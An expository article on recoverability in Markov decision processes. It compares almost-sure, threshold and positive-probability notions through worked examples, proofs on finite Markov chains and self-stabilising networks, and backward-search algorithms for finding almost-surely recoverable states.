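# Almost-sure, positive-probability and threshold recoverability in Markov decision processes

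## Markov decision processes and three meanings of recoverable

Recoverability is a system's ability to return to a chosen set of good states after leaving them. A robot that has nudged a cup to the edge of a table can usually pull it back, but if the cup falls and rolls under a cupboard, the robot may be unable to retrieve it. Recoverability matters in program verification, robotics, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error.

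If every action has one fixed outcome, a state either has a way back or has none. When outcomes are random, an action may lead back most of the time and to a dead end otherwise, or it may lead back only after a very long run of failures. "The system can return" could then mean that it returns with probability one, that it has a positive chance of returning, or that its chance of returning is at least a chosen threshold. Authors use "recoverable" for all three.

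### States, actions and the chance of return

The usual model for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a choice of actions in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues on checking such models by computer, splits each move into two steps, first choosing an action and then drawing the next state at random from that action's distribution. The basic version has finitely many states and actions, and whoever chooses the actions sees the current state and knows the probabilities.

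The robot and its cup form a small MDP with three states, in which the cup is in the middle of the table, at the edge, or on the floor out of reach. When the cup is at the edge, the robot has two actions, with invented probabilities. It can grip the cup, which moves it back to the middle with probability 0.8; if its fingers slip, the cup stays at the edge. It can also sweep the cup inward with the side of its hand, which moves it to the middle with probability 0.95 and knocks it to the floor with probability 0.05.

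A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. It may use the whole history and may choose at random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. For example, "grip whenever the cup is at the edge" is memoryless, whereas "grip twice, then sweep" depends on past actions. Fixing a memoryless policy leaves no choices, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model whose state changes by chance alone.

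Let H be the safe set, the states to which the system must be able to return. Here H contains only "cup in the middle". The return probability of a state s is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching H from s:

V(s) = max over policies π of Pr(reach H, starting from s and following π).

A state already in H has V = 1. A state from which no policy can reach H at all has V = 0 and is a trap state, like the cup on the floor. An action's return probability is the average of V over the outcomes of that action:

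Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

For the cup at the edge, the policy that keeps gripping fails n times in a row with probability 0.2ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so V(edge) = 1. Gripping has Q = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 1 = 1, and sweeping has Q = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95. Outside H, V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) among the actions in s, though solving for V in a large model takes more work than it does here.

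These numbers depend on the whole model, so the same hand motion can be recoverable in one room and not in another. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is a suite of simulated robot tasks in which some damage is permanent. In one task, objects that fall off a table land out of the arm's reach, while a paired version has a tray below the edge, close enough for the arm to pick the object up again. With such a tray under the cup, the Q of sweeping rises from 0.95 to 1.

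V accounts only for whether the process reaches H. Many applications also forbid certain states along the way. We can model this by replacing every action in a forbidden state with one that stays there forever. A path that enters a forbidden state before reaching H then no longer counts as a return.

The definition takes the maximum over policies because recoverability depends on what the best policy can achieve. Forejt and colleagues call a policy an "adversary" because, in verification, an unknown environment often makes the choices, and the analyst wants to know the worst case as well as the best. In their running example, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or by a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. After a complete failure, it can reset or stay down. The best policy finishes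 the task with probability 1. The worst takes the risky procedure, never resets, and finishes with probability 0.5.

In a finite MDP, some policy attains the maximum probability of return. This needs proof because there are infinitely many policies that use the history, and their return probabilities might approach a limit that none of them attains. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) argues that memoryless policies that never randomise do as well as any others, and there are only finitely many of them, so one is best. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) includes a slightly stronger statement among its known results, that a single memoryless policy attains the maximum from every state.

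### The three notions and how they nest

For a fixed number p strictly between 0 and 1, the three meanings of "recoverable" are three tests on V, or on Q if the question is about an action.

| Notion | State s passes if | Action a in s passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-surely recoverable | V(s) = 1 | Q(s,a) = 1 |
| p-recoverable | V(s) ≥ p | Q(s,a) ≥ p |
| Positively recoverable | V(s) > 0 | Q(s,a) > 0 |

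An action is permitted under a given notion of recoverability if it passes that notion's test in the current state. Its Q-value is the value of taking the action and then following the best policy, so a policy that keeps choosing permitted actions arbitrarily may do worse.

Every almost-surely recoverable state is p-recoverable, because 1 is at least p, and every p-recoverable state is positively recoverable, because p is above 0. The same holds for actions. Neither converse holds in general. In a variant of their running example, Forejt and colleagues remove the reset and change the safe procedure so that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and restarts with probability 0.6. Repeating it succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the risky procedure, so V at the starting state falls from 1 to 0.75. That state is still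 positively recoverable, but it is p-recoverable only for p up to 0.75 and is no longer almost-surely recoverable.

The three tests for recoverability agree when neither the model nor the policy involves chance, because V is then either 0 or 1. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) models a car whose next state follows from its current state and action. It starts from a given driving policy and the set of states in which that policy keeps the car safe forever. A state outside that set is recoverable if some edited policy can bring the car back to the set safely in finite time. In such a model, a policy that never randomises produces a single path from each starting state, and that path either returns to the set or does not.

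Once chance enters, current papers diverge. The almost-sure notion is the one in Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, a method for robots such as a rover that may skid on unfamiliar ground. Their rover may enter a state only if it can get back to the states already established as safe with probability 1, without passing through an unsafe one. They describe this as a "guaranteed" trajectory back, and add that the path may be arbitrarily long although the expected arrival time is finite. (Their formal definition speaks of a sequence of actions, which sounds like a plan fixed in advance. The method itself replans as the robot moves, so what it needs is a policy.)

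*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a threshold. A learning system proposes actions, and a simpler, trusted backup controller can take over. A state is "ε-recoverable" if taking one action from the learned policy and then following the backup controller returns the system, within N steps and with probability at least 1 − ε, to a region where that controller can keep it. Here 1 − ε corresponds to p. The test is stricter than V(s) ≥ p because it sets a deadline and relies on the backup controller, which need not be the best one. A state can therefore fail the test even though a better controller, or the same one with more time, would bring it back. Because the learned policy chooses the first action, the test evaluates a proposed action and is closer to Q than to V.

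Shaik and Venkataraman use a notion close to positive-probability recoverability. Their simulator saves a state, searches for ways back to the starting conditions, and labels the state irreversible only if it finds none. A single path back is enough to avoid the label, however unlikely that path might be in practice. The labels seem to be an upper bound on irreversibility, although Shaik and Venkataraman present them as a lower bound. Any path the search finds shows that return is possible, but the search may miss paths that exist, and these misses inflate the number of states labelled irreversible.

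### Probability one is not certainty

Calling almost-sure recovery "guaranteed" can be misleading, because recovery can have probability 1 even if some possible sequence of outcomes never leads to it. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which drops below any positive number as n grows, so the coin eventually lands heads with probability 1. An endless run of tails is still possible, but it has probability 0.

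The same is true of the cup. The fingers could slip on every attempt, forever, although this has probability zero. Gripping therefore leads to recovery almost surely but not with literal certainty, which would require the system to get back under every possible sequence of outcomes.

Philosophers have argued over whether a possible event should ever get probability zero. Some would give the endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number but not zero. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this cannot work. If x is the probability of heads on every toss, then heads on every toss after the first should also have probability x, because it is an event of the same form. But the whole run needs one more head at the start, so x = x/2, and x must be 0. This argument depends on giving both events the same probability because they have the same structure.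 Howson (2019) disputes the argument in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*. The dispute does not affect the theory of MDPs, which uses ordinary real numbers, because the only non-negative real number below 1/2ⁿ for every n is zero.

In computer science, the difference between certainty and probability 1 matters in practice because it affects how long a player may need to reach a target. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) studies games in which two players move simultaneously. A player wins "surely" if every possible course of the game reaches the target, and "almost surely" if the game reaches it with probability 1. In one example, a player throws snowballs at one of two windows while an opponent stands behind one of them. If the thrower picks a window by coin flip each round, the opponent gets hit with probability 1/2 wherever she stands,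 so the thrower wins almost surely but not surely. When a player can win surely, the number of states bounds the number of rounds. When a player can win only almost surely, there is a bound only on the expected number of rounds.

De Alfaro and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of win, "limit-sure", where the player can make the probability of winning as close to 1 as he likes but not equal to 1. In their example, a player hides behind a small hill and wants to run home past an opponent who has a single snowball. If he runs with a small probability q in each round, he gets home with probability at least 1 − q, because she hits him only if she throws in the same round that he runs. He cannot set q to zero, because then he never runs and she can wait forever. They note that this gap does not arise in MDPs, where the system faces chance and no opponent. In an MDP, V(s) = 1 therefore means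 that some policy returns with probability one, not just that policies can come arbitrarily close.

### One state, four actions

A model small enough to compute by hand illustrates how much the three notions can differ. A machine is in state W, outside H, and has four actions.

Action a leads to a repair state D, where the only action is to try a repair. Each try reaches H with probability 0.000001 and otherwise leaves the machine in D. Action b reaches H immediately with probability 0.999999 and otherwise leaves the machine in X, where it is permanently broken. Action c reaches H with probability 0.01 and X otherwise. Action d leads straight to X.

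X is a trap state, so V(X) = 0. From D, the probability that n tries all fail is 0.999999ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, however slowly, so V(D) = 1. The rest is averaging:

- Q(W,a) = V(D) = 1
- Q(W,b) = 0.999999 · 1 + 0.000001 · 0 = 0.999999
- Q(W,c) = 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.01
- Q(W,d) = V(X) = 0

With p = 0.9 the verdicts are these:

| Action in W | Q | Almost-sure | Threshold, p = 0.9 | Positive |
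|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: slow repair | 1 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| b: quick return, tiny risk | 0.999999 | not permitted | permitted | permitted |
| c: long shot | 0.01 | not permitted | not permitted | permitted |
| d: certain breakage | 0 | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted |

The state W itself is almost-surely recoverable, since one good action is enough for that, whatever d would do.

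By the almost-sure column, a is acceptable and b is not, but few people would choose that way. Action a needs a million tries on average, which would take almost two years at one try per minute, while b nearly always brings the machine back in one step. Even after a million tries of a, the machine is still in D with probability of about 0.37. If the goal is to have the machine back by a deadline, b is more likely to succeed for every deadline short of about 13.8 million tries. At that point, the chance that a is still stuck falls below b's one-in-a-million chance of breakage. For longer deadlines, a is more likely to succeed, but the difference in probability is less than 0.000001.

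The positive column, by contrast, is too permissive. It counts c as recoverable, just like a and b, even though c destroys the machine 99 times in 100.

The threshold column depends on p. For p up to 0.01, it permits a, b and c, as the positive notion does. For p above 0.01 and up to 0.999999, it permits a and b. Above 0.999999, it permits only a, as the almost-sure notion does. Every finite MDP has only finitely many values of Q, so some low threshold reproduces the positive column and some high threshold reproduces the almost-sure column. How low or high these thresholds must be depends on the model's transition probabilities.

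The almost-sure and positive verdicts depend only on the transition graph, which records the outcomes each action can have. Changing the repair chance in D from one in a million to one half, or to one in a trillion, leaves Q(W,a) at 1. Computer scientists call questions of this kind qualitative. Answering quantitative questions, such as whether Q is at least 0.9, requires the probabilities themselves. In the transition graph, b and c look the same because each can lead to either H or X. So b fails the almost-sure test with a breakage chance of one in a million, just as c fails it with a chance of 99 in 100.

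## Possible return and certain return in Markov chains, from 1982

The theory of these questions began with computer programs that toss coins. Several processes may run such a program together, and a scheduler picks which of them moves next. This fits the MDP model, with the possible contents of memory as the states, the coin tosses as the source of randomness, and the scheduler as the policy. The program finishes if it reaches H, the set of states in which its job is done.

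Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1982), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite-state program of this kind to reach a set of goal states with probability one under every fair schedule, roughly one that does not neglect any process forever. The proof method uses only the "topology of the transitions", not the values of the probabilities, so a computer can check the conditions from the transition graph. Hart and colleagues also found limits to what coin tossing can achieve. For example, no protocol that treats all processes alike can both keep two of them from using a shared resource at once and ensure that none waits for it forever.

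Probability one remained the main concern for some years. According to Katoen's *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* (2016), the first papers on automatic verification of probabilistic models were about whether a program has a property with probability one, and methods for computing the exact probability came later. However, Hart and Sharir's *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1983) presented several ways to compute the worst-case probability of reaching the goal states, and characterised the cases in which it equals 1.

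In 1985 Moshe Vardi considered richer specifications, written in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". His general method took triply exponential time. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) gave faster methods in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. These take time exponential in the length of the specification for a program without a scheduler, and doubly exponential for a program with one. They also proved that the double exponential is unavoidable. The time grows only linearly with the size of the program without a scheduler, and quadratically with one, which matters more in practice because specifications tend to be short and programs long.

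In this literature, a concurrent program is correct only if it succeeds with probability one under every scheduler, whereas V is defined by the best policy. A Markov chain has only one policy, so this difference disappears, and the main theorem is easiest to prove in that case.

### Why the probabilities do not matter in a finite chain

If a Markov chain has finitely many states and every state it can enter has a path to H, then the chain reaches H with probability one, however unlikely those paths are.

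To prove this, let n be the number of states and e the smallest nonzero transition probability. A shortest path to H never visits the same state twice, so it has at most n − 1 steps, and the chain takes each step with probability at least e. From any state, the chain therefore reaches H within the next n steps with probability at least eⁿ. (The exponent n − 1 would also do.)

Now divide time into blocks of n steps. If the chain has not reached H by the end of a block, it is in a state that still has a path to H. The next block then succeeds with probability at least eⁿ, whatever happened before. So the probability that k blocks in a row all fail is at most

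(1 − eⁿ)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows.

With n = 3 and e = 0.1, each block of three steps succeeds with probability at least 0.001, and k blocks all fail with probability at most 0.999ᵏ. After 1,000 blocks, or 3,000 steps, this bound is still about 0.37. It first falls below one in a million after 13,809 blocks, or about 41,000 steps.

The converse also holds. If, before visiting H, the chain can enter a state with no path to H, it does so with positive probability and then never returns, so the return probability is below 1. Return therefore has probability 1 exactly when every state the chain can enter before H has a path to H. Whether return is almost sure thus depends only on the transition graph.

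Courcoubetis and Yannakakis reach the same conclusion from another standard fact about finite chains. With probability 1, a chain enters a bottom component, a set of states that are all reachable from one another and that no transition leaves, and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. If the chain stops when it reaches H, its return probability depends on which bottom components it can reach. The probability is 1 if all of them lie in H, 0 if none do, and strictly between 0 and 1 if only some do. Only in the last case do we need the values of the transition probabilities to compute it. Sorting the states into these three groups takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

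With infinitely many states there may be no smallest e, and the theorem can fail.

The transition probabilities do affect how long return takes. The block argument bounds the average number of steps by n/eⁿ, which is 3,000 in the example above. This bound is often far too high. For example, suppose a chain has states 1, 2 and H, each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 0.1, and a failure sends the chain back to state 1. It takes 110 steps on average to reach H. But sometimes the average does grow exponentially with n. A chain that returns only after 30 heads in a row from a fair coin has 31 states, and every transition has probability one half or more. Return takes 2³¹ − 2 tosses on average, or about 68 years at one toss per second.

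### Decision processes without traps

The theorem carries over to MDPs. Suppose that a finite MDP has no trap states, so that from every state some policy has a chance of reaching H. Define the distance of a state outside H as the smallest number of steps in which the system could reach H from there. Every such state has at least one action that can lead to a state one step closer to H, because a shortest path to H starts with such an action. Let the policy choose such an action in each state outside H.

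This policy is memoryless, so it turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Every state in that chain has a path to H along which the distance falls by one at each step, so the chain reaches H with probability one by the block argument. Therefore V = 1 in every state, and Q = 1 for every action because Q averages V over the action's outcomes.

So without traps the three notions coincide, and every state and every action passes all three tests. If we could show that a finite model of a robot contains no trap states, we wouldn't need to choose between the notions or pick a value for p. But the tests would also be useless for choosing actions. Suppose the robot with the cup can only grip or do nothing. Doing nothing has Q = 1, because the robot can still grip afterwards, but a robot that always does nothing never gets the cup back.

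The notions can therefore disagree only in a model with traps, though they do not always disagree in one. If the broken machine of the earlier example had only action a, the slow repair, and action d, which breaks it for good, all three notions would permit a and forbid d. They disagree in the original example because b and c can each end in H or in a trap.

### Waiting does not add up to return

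The block argument does not prove that a system is certain to return whenever its probability of return is at least one half at every moment, even though the system seems to get infinitely many chances.

In one example, a state has two actions. Waiting leaves the system where it is, and trying reaches H with probability 0.5 and a trap with probability 0.5. The best policy eventually tries, so V = 0.5. No policy can do better, because the only action that can reach H also risks the trap. V stays at 0.5 however long the system waits. If it waits forever, it never enters the trap and could return with probability 0.5 at every moment, but it never does.

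The block argument fails here because it needs a policy that keeps making attempts and can try again after each failure. Waiting involves no attempts, and trying allows only one. In the cup example, by contrast, the robot can grip again after a slip.

A zero-one law due to Hart, Sharir and Pnueli gives the precise condition. Morgan (1996), in *Proof rules for probabilistic loops*, states it for a process that must escape from some set of states. If the probability of eventual escape is at least some fixed p > 0 from every state in the set, then the process escapes with probability one. The escape need not happen within a fixed number of steps, so this is more general than the block argument.

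For a Markov chain, the law has a short proof. Let u(s) be the probability that the chain never escapes from s, and let m be the smallest number that is at least as large as every u(s). By assumption m is at most 1 − p, so it is below 1. To stay in the set forever, the chain must stay there for the first t steps and then never escape from wherever it is. This gives

u(s) ≤ m · Pr(no escape in the first t steps).

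As t grows, the probability on the right tends to u(s), so u(s) ≤ m · u(s). Since m is below 1, u(s) must be 0.

The law applies to one chain, and therefore to one fixed policy. In the waiting example, V = 0.5 is the return probability of the policy that tries, whereas the system is following the policy that waits, whose return probability is 0. If the system instead follows the policy that tries, it can enter the trap, and from there its return probability is 0. Neither policy meets the condition of the law. It follows that a rule requiring the system to stay p-recoverable at all times does not ensure that it ever returns. (The waiting state is also a very small end component, a part of the model in which a policy can keep the system forever.)

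Morgan also gives the example of the martingale, in which a gambler makes fair bets, doubling his stake after every loss and stopping at his first win. With unlimited money he would finish one unit ahead with probability 1. With a capital of 7 he can afford stakes of 1, 2 and 4, and with probability 1/8 he loses all three and has nothing left for the next stake of 8. Before every bet he can afford, his chance of finishing ahead is at least 1/2, but his overall chance is 7/8. A capital of 1,023 raises it to 1,023/1,024, and no finite capital raises it to 1.

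### Self-stabilising networks

The theory of self-stabilising networks uses the distinction between possible and certain return. A self-stabilising network resumes correct behaviour by itself after a temporary fault, whatever state the fault leaves it in. Here H is the set of "legitimate" states, from which the network always behaves correctly.

Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, compare three versions of this property. All three require that a network in a legitimate state goes on behaving correctly, and they differ in how it must get there:

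- Under self-stabilisation, every possible run from every state reaches a legitimate state.
- Under probabilistic stabilisation, the network reaches a legitimate state from every state with probability one.
- Under weak stabilisation, every state has at least one run that reaches a legitimate state.

Self-stabilisation thus makes recovery literally certain, which de Alfaro and colleagues call winning "surely". If we treat the scheduler as the policy, weak stabilisation means that every state is positively recoverable, which rules out traps.

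Ted Herman's token ring, published in 1990, is a well-known example of probabilistic stabilisation. The processors in a ring pass a token around to decide whose turn it is, and a fault may leave several tokens in circulation. Identical deterministic processors cannot always remove the extra tokens. If the tokens are evenly spaced and all processors move at once, every processor holding a token does the same thing, and the tokens stay evenly spaced forever. Herman's processors toss coins to break this symmetry.

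Morgan proves convergence for a close variant. N processors start with one token each. At every step each processor passes all its tokens clockwise with probability p, or keeps them with probability 1 − p. The aim is for one processor to hold all N tokens. (If the processors count their tokens modulo 2, so that pairs cancel out, this is very nearly Herman's protocol. N must then be odd.)

The shortest stretch of the ring that contains all the tokens gets shorter if the processor at its rear end passes its tokens and the one at its front end keeps them. This happens with probability at least p(1 − p), whatever the processors in between do. The stretch can also grow, but never beyond the size of the ring. Its length therefore meets the conditions of a rule in Morgan, which generalises the way programmers prove that ordinary loops end. Under this rule, a process reaches its goal with probability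 one if some whole-number quantity stays within fixed bounds and, at every step before the goal, has at least a fixed positive chance of falling. In a finite system, such a quantity always exists if the process finishes with probability one, because the distance to the goal meets these conditions.

For five processors and p = 1/2, the stretch is at most four links long. Four steps in a row shorten it to nothing with probability at least (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. By the block argument, the ring needs at most 4 · 256 = 1,024 steps on average.

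### Turning possible recovery into probability one

Weak stabilisation is easier to achieve than self-stabilisation, and some tasks, such as choosing a leader among identical machines, allow only weak stabilisation. Suppose four machines stand in a line and their states read the same in both directions. If all machines that can act do so at once, mirror images make the same move, so the states remain symmetric and no single machine ever stands out as the leader. Devismes and colleagues give protocols for this problem that can succeed from every state, given a lucky order of moves. They call weak stabilisation "stronger" than self-stabilisation because it solves more problems, although it is a weaker guarantee.

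Gouda (2001) introduced weak stabilisation in *The Theory of Weak Stabilization* and argued that it is a good approximation of full stabilisation. According to Devismes and colleagues, he showed that a finite, weakly stabilising network always recovers if its runs meet a demanding fairness condition. Whenever a state occurs infinitely often in a run, each transition out of that state must also occur infinitely often.

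Ordinary fairness, under which every process that is able to move infinitely often eventually moves, is not enough. Devismes and colleagues show this using a ring of six processes with two tokens on opposite sides. The scheduler moves the tokens alternately, so the gap between them keeps switching between three places and two. Every process gets its turn, but the tokens never meet.

If the scheduler instead picks one of the two token holders at random each time, the gap is equally likely to shrink or grow by one. The gap then follows a random walk until the tokens meet and merge, which takes nine moves on average from opposite sides of the ring. More generally, Devismes and colleagues prove that a finite, weakly stabilising network recovers with probability one if the scheduler chooses at random among the processes that can move. The block argument applies because weak stabilisation gives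 every state a path to H, and the random scheduler gives every step on that path a positive probability.

A real network may not have a random scheduler. For networks in which all processes move at once, Devismes and colleagues add the randomness to the processes themselves. Each process that is about to act first tosses a coin, and acts only if it lands heads. Any group of these processes might then move, so every path that was possible under some order of moves is still possible. The modified network recovers with probability one.

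The coin tosses sometimes let processes move together, which can make an otherwise unreachable goal reachable. In one of their examples, two processes each hold a bit, and the goal is for both bits to be true. A process may set its bit to true if both bits are false, and must reset it to false if only its own bit is true. If the processes always move one at a time, they can't reach the goal from any other state, because the first to set its bit has to reset it. With the coin tosses, both processes act together from the all-false state with probability 1/4, and the pair reaches the goal in eight steps on average. The choice of scheduler changes the transition graph, and the theorem applies only to the graph that the actual scheduler allows.

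A network that recovers with probability one can still take a very long time to do so. Yamauchi, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2011), in *Probabilistic Stabilization under Probabilistic Schedulers*, describe a network of two processes in which the scheduler activates both together with probability ε and otherwise activates just one. The network recovers with probability one for every ε above zero, but the expected time grows without limit as ε approaches zero. They also examine when a single finite bound on a network's expected recovery time holds for every scheduler in a certain class, whose members pick processes at random with fixed probabilities. For schedulers that activate at most one process at a time, such a bound exists if and only if each process, moving alone, would bring the network to a legitimate state from any starting point. Otherwise a scheduler can nearly always pick a process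 whose moves alone do not lead there, which makes the expected wait for the other processes arbitrarily long.

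## Computing where return is possible and where it can be made certain, 1985 to 2003

In a finite model with traps, some states are almost-surely recoverable, some are only positively recoverable, and the trap states are neither. Two basic algorithms sort the states into these groups by searching the transition graph backward from H. One finds the states from which return is possible, and the other finds those from which some policy returns with probability one.

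Courcoubetis and Yannakakis take their model from Vardi's 1985 paper, in which a scheduler picks the next state in some states and the next state is random in the others. The system can choose its action but not the outcome, and the two algorithms differ in what they require of an action's outcomes.

### Where return is possible

The first algorithm collects states in a set R.

```
1  R := H
2  repeat
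3      for every state s outside R:
4          if some action in s has some outcome in R, add s to R
5  until a whole pass adds nothing
6  return R
```

Line 1 starts with the states that need no return. Lines 2 and 3 go through the remaining states repeatedly. Line 4 adds a state to R as soon as one of its actions could lead there, however small the probability. Line 5 ends the search when no such state is left, and line 6 returns the result.

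In the machine from the earlier example, action a leads from W to the repair state D, b and c each lead to H or to the broken state X, and d leads to X. Trying a repair in D leads to H or back to D. The example now also includes a state E, whose only action leads to H or X with probability 0.5 each. The search starts with H and adds D, E and W, since each has an action that can lead straight to H. It never adds X, because the machine cannot leave X.

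Every state in R has a path to H, because line 4 adds a state only if one step can take it to a state that already has such a path. Conversely, if the search left out a state with a path to H, some step on that path would go from outside R into R, and line 4 would have added the state before that step. R therefore contains exactly the positively recoverable states, and the states outside it are the traps.

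Let n be the number of states and m the number of transitions, counting one for each possible outcome of each action. Every pass except the last adds a state, so there are at most n passes, and the simple version takes time proportional to n · m. Buffet, in *Fast Reachability Analysis for Uncertain SSPs*, avoids the repeated passes by giving each state a list of "parents", the states that can lead to it in one step. After adding a state, the search checks only that state's parents, so it follows each transition once and takes time roughly proportional to m.

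### Two shortcuts that fail

If line 4 were stricter and added a state only when some action has *every* outcome in R, the search would find only the states from which the system can return with literal certainty. It could miss states from which return is almost sure. In the example, the stricter search stops immediately. A repair attempt can leave the machine in D, which is not yet in R, so the search never adds D, although V(D) = 1.

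Another algorithm, by Buffet, works outward from the traps in stochastic shortest path problems, where a planner tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. After finding the dead ends, it marks a state "dangerous" if every action there can lead to a dangerous state. (The printed pseudocode omits marking the dead ends themselves, without which the marking never starts, but the intention is clear.) In the example, the algorithm correctly marks X and E and leaves W unmarked, because action a avoids X.

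The test fails on the previous section's waiting example, where waiting changes nothing and trying leads to H or a trap. Waiting is never dangerous, so the test does not mark the state, even though the probability of return from it is only 0.5.

### A search within a search

The correct algorithm keeps a set C of candidates, which starts as the set of all states and shrinks. In each round, it searches backward from H using only actions that cannot lead out of C. Forejt and colleagues give it in essentially this form:

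```
 1  C := all states
 2  repeat
 3      R := H
 4      repeat
 5          for every state s in C but outside R:
 6              if some action in s has every outcome in C
 7                  and at least one outcome in R, add s to R
 8      until a whole pass adds nothing
 9      finished := (R = C)
10      C := R
11  until finished
12  return C
```

Line 1 makes every state a candidate. Line 2 opens the outer loop, and line 3 restarts the search from H in each round. Lines 4 to 8 are the earlier backward search with an extra condition. The action must not be able to leave the candidates (line 6), and the same action must be able to reach a state already found in this round (line 7). Line 9 checks whether the search found every candidate. Line 10 discards the candidates it missed, and line 11 starts another round if it discarded any. Line 12 returns the remaining candidates.

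Here are the rounds for the machine with the extra state E:

| Round | Candidates at the start | Found by the inner loop | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, W, D, X, E | H, W, D, E | X |
| 2 | H, W, D, E | H, D, W | E |
| 3 | H, W, D | H, D, W | none |

In round 1 every outcome is a candidate, so the condition in line 6 excludes nothing, and the round removes the traps just as the first algorithm does. In round 2, X is no longer a candidate, which rules out the only action in E and actions b and c in W. The inner loop now has to add D first, which it can do because a repair leads to H or D and both are candidates. Only then can it add W, through action a, whereas in round 1 W qualified through b or c. Round 3 finds the same three states, so the algorithm stops.

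A trap can affect states many steps away. Suppose we add a state E₂ whose only action leads to H or E with equal probability, then a state E₃ whose only action leads to H or E₂, and so on. The algorithm drops E in round 2, E₂ in round 3, and one more state in each later round. The return probability of Eₖ is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the algorithm drops E₂₀ in round 21 even though its return probability is about 0.999999.

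### Why both conditions must hold for the same action

Without the condition in line 6, every round would repeat the first algorithm, and E would stay. A policy that can leave the candidates may enter a state from which return is no longer almost sure, and the overall return probability is then below 1.

Staying among the candidates is not enough either, as the waiting example shows. Round 1 drops the trap. In round 2, waiting keeps the system among the candidates but brings it no closer to H, while trying can lead to H but also to the trap. Neither action meets both conditions, so the algorithm correctly drops the state.

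Forejt and colleagues trace the algorithm on a case where the lack of progress is less obvious. In their running example, the starting state leads to a choice state, whose actions are the safe and the risky procedure. They take complete failure as the target, to find out whether a hostile scheduler could cause it with probability one. Round 1 drops the success state because the system never leaves it. Round 2 drops the choice state because either procedure might succeed. It also drops the starting state, whose only action leads to the choice state. The choice state was still a candidate when the round began, but the inner loop never reaches it from the target. Only the target remains, so the scheduler cannot force complete failure with probability one.

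Once the algorithm has finished, a system that picks any action whose outcomes all lie in C will stay in C, but it may circle there forever. It must pick actions that also have an outcome closer to H. In their university lectures *Principles of AI Planning*, Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) number each state by the pass of the final inner loop in which it first appears. The policy then picks an action that keeps every outcome in C and has at least one outcome with a number lower than the current state's.

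### Proof of correctness

We have to show that the final set C contains exactly the states with V = 1.

First, every state in C has V = 1. In the last round, the inner loop found every state of C again. In each state of C outside H, let the policy choose the action that led the inner loop to add that state. Every outcome of this action lies in C, so the system stays in C until it reaches H. At least one outcome is a state that the inner loop had added earlier, so repeated steps of this kind give a path to H from every state of C. By the theorem on finite Markov chains from the previous section, the system reaches H with probability one.

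Second, the algorithm never drops a state with V = 1. Let A be the set of all such states. At the start, C contains every state, so it contains A. It is enough to show that if C contains A at the start of a round, the inner loop finds all of A.

Let π be a memoryless policy that attains the maximum return probability from every state, which exists by the first section. Take a state s in A but outside H. Its return probability of 1 is the average of V over the outcomes of the action that π chooses. None of these values exceeds 1, so they all equal 1. Every outcome therefore lies in A, and hence in C, which is the condition in line 6.

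Since π returns from s with probability one, some path under π leads from s to H, and by the same reasoning every state on that path before H is in A. The last state before H has an action with an outcome in H and every outcome in C, so the inner loop adds it. The state before that has an action that can lead to the one just added, again with every outcome in C, so the loop adds it too. Continuing backward along the path, the loop eventually adds s. The round therefore keeps all of A, and so does every later round.

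The proof depends only on which transition probabilities are zero, so the transition graph determines whether almost-sure return is possible in MDPs, as it does in Markov chains.

### Running time

Each outer round except the last drops at least one state, and each inner pass except the last adds at least one. Nebel and Mattmüller therefore bound the number of passes by n², with at most n rounds of at most n passes each. If every pass goes through all m transitions, the total time is at most proportional to n² · m. If the algorithm keeps a list of each state's parents, one round takes time proportional to m, which reduces the total to n · m. Later algorithms are faster than this. For a model with 1,000 states and 10,000 transitions, the n² · m bound is ten billion steps and the n · m bound is ten million.

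The chain E, E₂, E₃, … shows that the number of rounds can grow in proportion to n. In many models it is much smaller, because one round often removes many states.

Checking for return with probability one under *every* policy, the standard for concurrent programs, does not require a nested search. Forejt and colleagues first find the states from which some policy can avoid H with certainty. They start with a set containing only H and search backward, adding a state only if every one of its actions has an outcome in the set. The states never added are those that can avoid H. A second backward search finds all states from which some policy could reach one of these states before H. The remaining states return with probability one under every policy. In the example, these are only H and D. W is excluded because a policy could choose d.

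### The same distinction in automated planning

Researchers in automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal, arrived at the same distinction. Their models often give an action several possible outcomes but no probabilities. In *Planning Based on Model Checking*, Nau (2012) describes these models, which we have called transition graphs, as MDPs without the probabilities. He recommends them when accurate probabilities are unavailable or when calculating with probabilities would introduce errors.

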